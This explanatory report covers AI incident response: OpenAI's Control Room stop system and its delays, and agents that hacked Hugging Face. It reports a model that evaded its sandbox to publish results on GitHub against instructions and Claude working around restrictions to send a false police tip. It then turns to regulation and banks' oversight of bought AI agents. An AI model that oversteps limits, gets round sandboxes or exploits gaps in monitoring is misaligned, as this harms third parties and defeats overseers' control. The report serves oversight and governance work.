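凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. When the job next asks the model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate, but there is a delay because this software briefly relies on a stored copy of the permission.

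If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it controls, so an agent gains nothing by disabling it. But a fault in Control Room could halt all of OpenAI's most advanced research at once, and after two or three such faults, researchers would probably start asking for exemptions. Control Room already covers all research with OpenAI's most advanced models and is being extended to other research. Products for customers have separate controls.

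In 35 seconds, an agent writing 100 tokens a second could produce another 3,500 tokens, enough for dozens of commands. Blocking the model also does not necessarily end a program the agent has already started or retrieve data it has sent elsewhere, so staff still need to shut down the sandbox and cancel passwords.

### Where the time goes

The 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the job. One of OpenAI's published misalignment reports separates the delays before that decision. The table compares them with the delays in the Hugging Face incident, counted from 8 July, when the agents regained internet access.

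| Delay | OpenAI's misalignment report | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| From the behaviour to an alert | Up to 15 minutes | About 11.5 days |
| From the alert to a human reader | 3 minutes | Not published |
| From there to stopping the run | 2.5 hours | At most 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert |

In the first case, almost 90% of the 2 hours 48 minutes passed after a person had seen the alert. Control Room would have saved most of that time if staff spent it finding the right job and shutting it down. If they spent it discussing whether to stop, the 30-minute rule would have saved about two hours and Control Room almost nothing. A company that publishes only how fast its stop button works leaves out the time staff take to press it, which is usually the longest part of the response.

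### Withdrawing a model from internal use

Ending one session is not enough when the problem is the model itself. For example, OpenAI described in July 2026 how it had paused internal use of a long-running model after fixed tests had missed some of its failures. The model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and staff liked using it.

thezvi quotes OpenAI's account at length. In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The instructions for the task itself told it to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting around the limits of its sandbox and then published them. Earlier models had given up at that point.

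OpenAI wrote new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better. It also added a monitor that can pause a session and notify the user, and gave users a better view of long sessions. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored staff access, under monitoring, and reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards after that.

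thezvi praises the company for withdrawing a useful model and describing the problem candidly, but argues that OpenAI mainly got better at catching the model and did much less about its tendency to break rules. The replay supports this criticism, because it measured how much misbehaviour the safeguards caught. A company could report two figures before restoring a model, the share of runs in which it still attempts something forbidden and the share of those attempts that the safeguards stop. If only the second improves, the company depends on its monitor continuing to work as the model becomes more capable.

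### Anthropic and the false police tip

An incident can also go unnoticed because it does little damage. On 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

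In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and a Business Times report on the same disclosures cover the case. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did no harm, but a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the tip, which the police called "unacceptable".

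OpenAI's agents eventually set off security software because they were taking over accounts and computers. Sending a false tip through a web form looks like ordinary internet use, so a company would normally find it only by reading what the agent did. Anthropic needed better monitoring coverage to notice the tip sooner, and a person responsible for contacting outsiders to tell the police sooner once it had noticed. OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' intrusion but contacted Hugging Face about a day after its own alert.

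### What incident reports tell other companies

OpenAI began to publish such cases more regularly in September 2026. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose them, and was published with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company.

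Other developers can use these reports to check their own systems, for example by looking for impossible tasks in their tests or for services that many supposedly isolated agents share. OpenAI also told the maker of the affected software about the flaws its agents had found, which helps everyone who uses the software.

Comparing several incident reports can reveal a pattern that one company might mistake for bad luck. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026), Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system. An independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly and left the model with internet access. A faulty set-up had also let Claude reach real computer systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Any company that sends models to outside testers now has good reason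 to confirm that tests meant to be offline have no internet access.

Companies still withhold many details. OpenAI calls one affected business "Organization 1", and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) refers to four unnamed services besides Hugging Face. Withholding a victim's name can be reasonable, especially before the victim has repaired its systems. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, so METR had to paraphrase others.

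A more important omission is the reasoning of the company's own staff. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the technical report for including essentially no direct quotations from the models' reasoning and nothing about what employees were thinking. OpenAI's shorter summary does quote the models, but neither document explains why the staff on call considered it safe to continue in June, or what happened to the internal team's May observation. Another company could learn more from answers to those two questions than from the list of 311 disabled file stores, because its own staff will face the same choice.

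The number of reports is also weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. Companies decide which cases to publish, so six reports in six months could come from a careful company with good monitors or from one that discloses only a small part of what it finds. Readers would need to know how many sessions the monitors read and how many alerts proved serious. Each report could also state when the behaviour began, when an alert went out, when a person read it and when the run stopped. Publishing these times would give little help to a competitor or an attacker.

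### California and the European Commission

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The allegation was still untested on 5 December, less than three weeks after the suit was filed.

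OpenAI's report may become important evidence, because OpenAI saw agents reach the internet in May and will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened in July. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring every incident report to include certain facts, so that a candid company reveals no more than its competitors have to.

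By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of the two companies as soon as that month. Since August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

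Whether European law covers the incident is uncertain. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). The Next Web's earlier article, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the reporting rules may not apply to the unreleased model involved. METR estimates that this model ran about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%, so the rules could apply only to the model that played the smaller part.

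Members of the US Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. OpenAI's experience suggests that such a law would need to cover more than the means of shutting a system down, because in June the on-call staff could have recommended stopping the test but advised against doing so.

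## Organisations that use AI systems built by others

Banks, hospitals and government agencies mostly buy their AI, often through a software company that has bought the model from a developer. These buyers cannot retrain the model or read its activations, and the supplier may choose when a new version arrives. The leading developers also generally show customers at most a summary of a model's chain of thought. Buyers therefore monitor mainly what the system does and the answers it gives.

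However, only the buyer knows exactly what the system is for. Suppose a bank buys an agent to process applications for personal loans. The agent reads payslips, asks applicants for missing documents and works out their annual income. The bank's own statistical model turns the income and the applicant's repayment history into a credit score, and a loan officer makes the decision. The supplier's monitor may record that the agent entered an income of $52,000, but only the bank knows that its lending rules exclude overtime and that the correct figure was therefore $44,000. The agent has not broken into anything or deceived anyone, so a monitor that looks for misconduct would find nothing to flag.

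### The working parts

The bank needs seven things to keep this agent under control.

| Part | For the loan agent |
|---|---|
| Inventory | An entry with the agent's purpose, supplier, model version, data and users |
| Named owner | The head of consumer lending, who answers for the results |
| Limits on permissions | The agent can read an applicant's documents and fill in the income field, but cannot approve loans or open other accounts |
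| Tests on the bank's own cases | 500 past applications for which staff have established the correct income |
| Logs | The documents read, the figure entered, the model version and any correction by an officer, stored on the bank's systems |
| Off switch | A duty manager in lending can cut off the agent's access at any hour |
| Route for reporting faults | A contact at the supplier, with a deadline for a reply |

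The inventory is hard to keep complete because suppliers add AI to software that the bank already uses. Jeannie Pumphrey, a veteran risk manager, warns in *Banks urged to track vendor AI use, before it's too late* that banks may be caught off guard if they do not track their suppliers' use of AI.

The agent's owner should come from the business team that uses it. *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?* (Serine, 2026) argues that this team cannot hand its responsibility to a supplier, a data science team or a policy document. Serine wants the team to specify whether the system drafts, recommends or acts, and at what point a person must decide. The team should also decide in advance who will judge whether the process is still acceptable after the supplier changes the model.

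Updates are the main reason for a bank to keep its own test cases. Suppose the agent gets the income right in 490 of the 500 old applications before an update, and in only 470 after it. Its error rate has risen from 2% to 6%, which for a bank with 20,000 applications a month means 1,200 wrong incomes a month instead of 400. A test on 50 applications might have shown one error before the update and three after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

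A supplier's own test results can be a poor guide to how an AI system will perform elsewhere. A 2021 study by Wong and colleagues used data from about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital to test a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer had reported that the tool gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it in 76% to 83% of comparisons. The researchers found that it did so in 63%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

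The off switch is only useful if the bank can manage without the agent. If staff need 15 minutes to process an application by hand, 20,000 applications a month take 5,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 36 people. A bank that no longer employs those people will hesitate to switch the agent off. It could plan to accept fewer applications for a week, or keep an older version of the agent available.

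### Model risk management in banking

Banks have more practice than most buyers at checking software that makes predictions, because they have long used statistical models to set prices, detect fraud and decide who gets a loan. *Model risk* is the danger of losing money through decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. American regulators issued guidance on managing this risk in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. The current guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, applies to "traditional statistical and quantitative models" and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic.

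*Validation* checks whether a model works as expected and where it stops being reliable. Validators examine the design and data, then compare the model's outputs with what actually happened. If the bank's credit score gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 of them should default. If 80 do, the score understates the risk. Validation normally comes before first use. A bank that urgently needs a model before it has been validated should limit its use or monitor it more closely.

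*Ongoing monitoring* means repeating these checks as customers, products and markets change. Defaults may take a year or more to appear, so the bank also needs earlier signs of trouble, such as a sudden change in the share of applicants with high scores.

The guidance also calls for *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by people who have expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed. A junior analyst might discover the 80 defaults and have no stake in the lending business, but she would lack standing if the head of lending could ignore her. In the three lines model, the second line does most of this work.

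All this applies to models that a bank buys, even if the supplier keeps the code, data and method secret. The bank is supposed to understand the design and development data as well as it can, have somebody validate the model, and compare its results with real outcomes.

The guidance is voluntary, and regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

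### Generative AI and agents in American banks

The April guidance explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of both. Meanwhile, each bank has to decide for itself which controls are suitable.

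In the loan example, the guidance covers the credit score but not the agent that supplies the income figure. A validator could still examine the agent's mistakes, because the guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as a source of risk. That reason would not apply to an agent that writes to customers and provides no input to a statistical model.

Regulators have some reason to treat these systems separately, because validators can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults but have no such figure for a conversation with a customer. Many agents, though, produce some outputs that can be checked, such as an applicant's income. A bank could apply validation, monitoring and effective challenge to that part of the agent's work without waiting for new guidance.

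In November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The main principle is that controls should be stricter where failure could have worse consequences, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

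The framework covers most of the working parts in the table. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document what an agent can do, which data it can reach and when somebody should suspend it, and update the document after any material change. For agents with more autonomy or more serious consequences, the bank may also test whether it can detect a failure, stop the agent and keep working. The framework distinguishes a *human in the loop*, who approves an action before it happens, from a *human on the loop*, who watches and can intervene. The loan officer is in the loop as long as she actually checks the income figure before approving a loan.

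The OCC deliberately uses "may" repeatedly in its framework for examiners. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the document creates no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably read it closely anyway, since it shows what an examiner might ask.

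State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners inspecting banks' AI, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. Regulators are also asking banks directly, among other things, whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

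### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act goes further and will make much of this compulsory, but those requirements do not apply yet. It places duties on *deployers*, organisations that use an AI system in their work. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess whether a person is creditworthy, decide who receives public benefits or set priorities among emergency patients. The bank's loan agent would probably count as high-risk in Europe because the bank uses its income figure to help decide who gets credit.

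These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in July, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the change is in force. For the uses listed above, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI in products that fall under EU product-safety law, it is 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, according to its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

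The European Commission's *Article 26* page reproduces the duties. A deployer of a high-risk system will have to:

- follow the supplier's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it if use according to the instructions may create a risk
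- report such a risk to the supplier and the authorities without undue delay, and a serious incident immediately, to the supplier first
- keep automatic logs for at least six months
- tell workers before using the system at their workplace, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them

A public authority must also check that the system is in an EU database, and must not use it if it isn't.

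A bank that complies with the rules on internal governance in EU financial law automatically meets the AI Act's duty to monitor. This exception mentions only monitoring, so a bank would be wise to assume that it must still suspend a risky system and report incidents.

Deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the supplier stores all the logs, a bank could comply and still have nothing to examine after an incident. Even organisations with their own logs may struggle to use them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anybody knows how to retrieve the logs.

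Every deployer, whatever the risk, already has a duty concerning its staff's knowledge of AI. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff knew enough. Since July they have only had to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. The new duty is easier for a small company to meet, but it also makes it much harder for a regulator to show that a company has done too little.

### How many organisations check their AI

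In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and most of those got them from the company that supplied their patient-record software. Only 61% of the hospitals using models had tested a model's accuracy on data from their own patients or health system, and 44% had tested for bias.

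These figures probably overstate how many hospitals monitor their AI continuously, because the hospitals reported on themselves and could answer yes after a single test. The survey also predates the widespread use of agents, so it provides little evidence of how well hospitals control them. Hospitals that had bought their models knew less about how the models worked and were less likely to have tested them than hospitals that had built their own.

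A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found a similar lack of knowledge in British finance. Of nearly 120 firms, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed the partial understanding largely to the use of models from outside suppliers. This makes monitoring harder, because a firm that doesn't know what its system was designed to do will find it hard to recognise a fault.

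### What only the supplier knows

Even careful testing won't tell a buyer everything it needs to know. The bank has to ask the supplier for the rest, preferably before it signs the contract, when it can still choose another one. The periods in the table are examples.

| Fact | Why the bank needs it | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| When the model or its standing instructions will change | An update can make earlier tests worthless | 30 days' notice, early access for testing and the right to keep the old version for six months |
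| Serious faults at other customers | The bank may have the same fault without noticing | Notice within 72 hours |
| What the supplier monitors and records | Each side may assume that the other is watching | A statement of coverage, and copies of the logs |
| Whether the bank's data has entered training | A model may do well on test cases it has already seen | A ban on training with the bank's test cases |
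| Which other companies are involved | The developer of the model may have no contract with the bank | A list of subcontractors, who must accept the same terms |

A supplier could promise all this and not do it, so the bank also needs a right to inspect records or see an independent assessor's report. Large suppliers may refuse to negotiate, especially with a small bank. The small bank's best protection may then be to give the agent fewer permissions.

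A bank that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could see the model's chain of thought and control its updates. But it would also have to do the monitoring and security work that a supplier might otherwise do. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and regulators are already asking about that.

American regulators are revising their guidance on suppliers too. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023) makes a bank as responsible for work it outsources as for work it does itself. A proposal from September 2026 would keep that principle but drop the lists of points to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring suppliers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal would also let banks leave low-risk suppliers out of their inventories. The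 comment period closed on 16 November.

The regulators want banks to concentrate on serious risks instead of completing checklists, and they acknowledge that the 2023 text has discouraged banks from using newer suppliers. For AI, though, the shorter text could weaken a bank's position with suppliers, because a bank can currently cite a regulator's list when it asks for logs or notice of updates. A looser inventory is also risky because a supplier of harmless office software can add an AI agent in its next update.

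The proposal helps small banks somewhat by recognising that they can manage supplier risk jointly. For example, forty banks that use the same loan agent could pay for one thorough test of each update and negotiate with the supplier as one large customer. Each bank would still have to test the agent on its own lending rules, because the shared test would not show whether the agent had wrongly counted overtime.

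Pumphrey also recommends exit plans. A bank may need one at short notice if a supplier raises its prices, withdraws a model or suspends it after an incident elsewhere. The plan should name a replacement and specify how the bank will get its logs back. The bank can also run the 500 test applications on the replacement before any customer depends on it.
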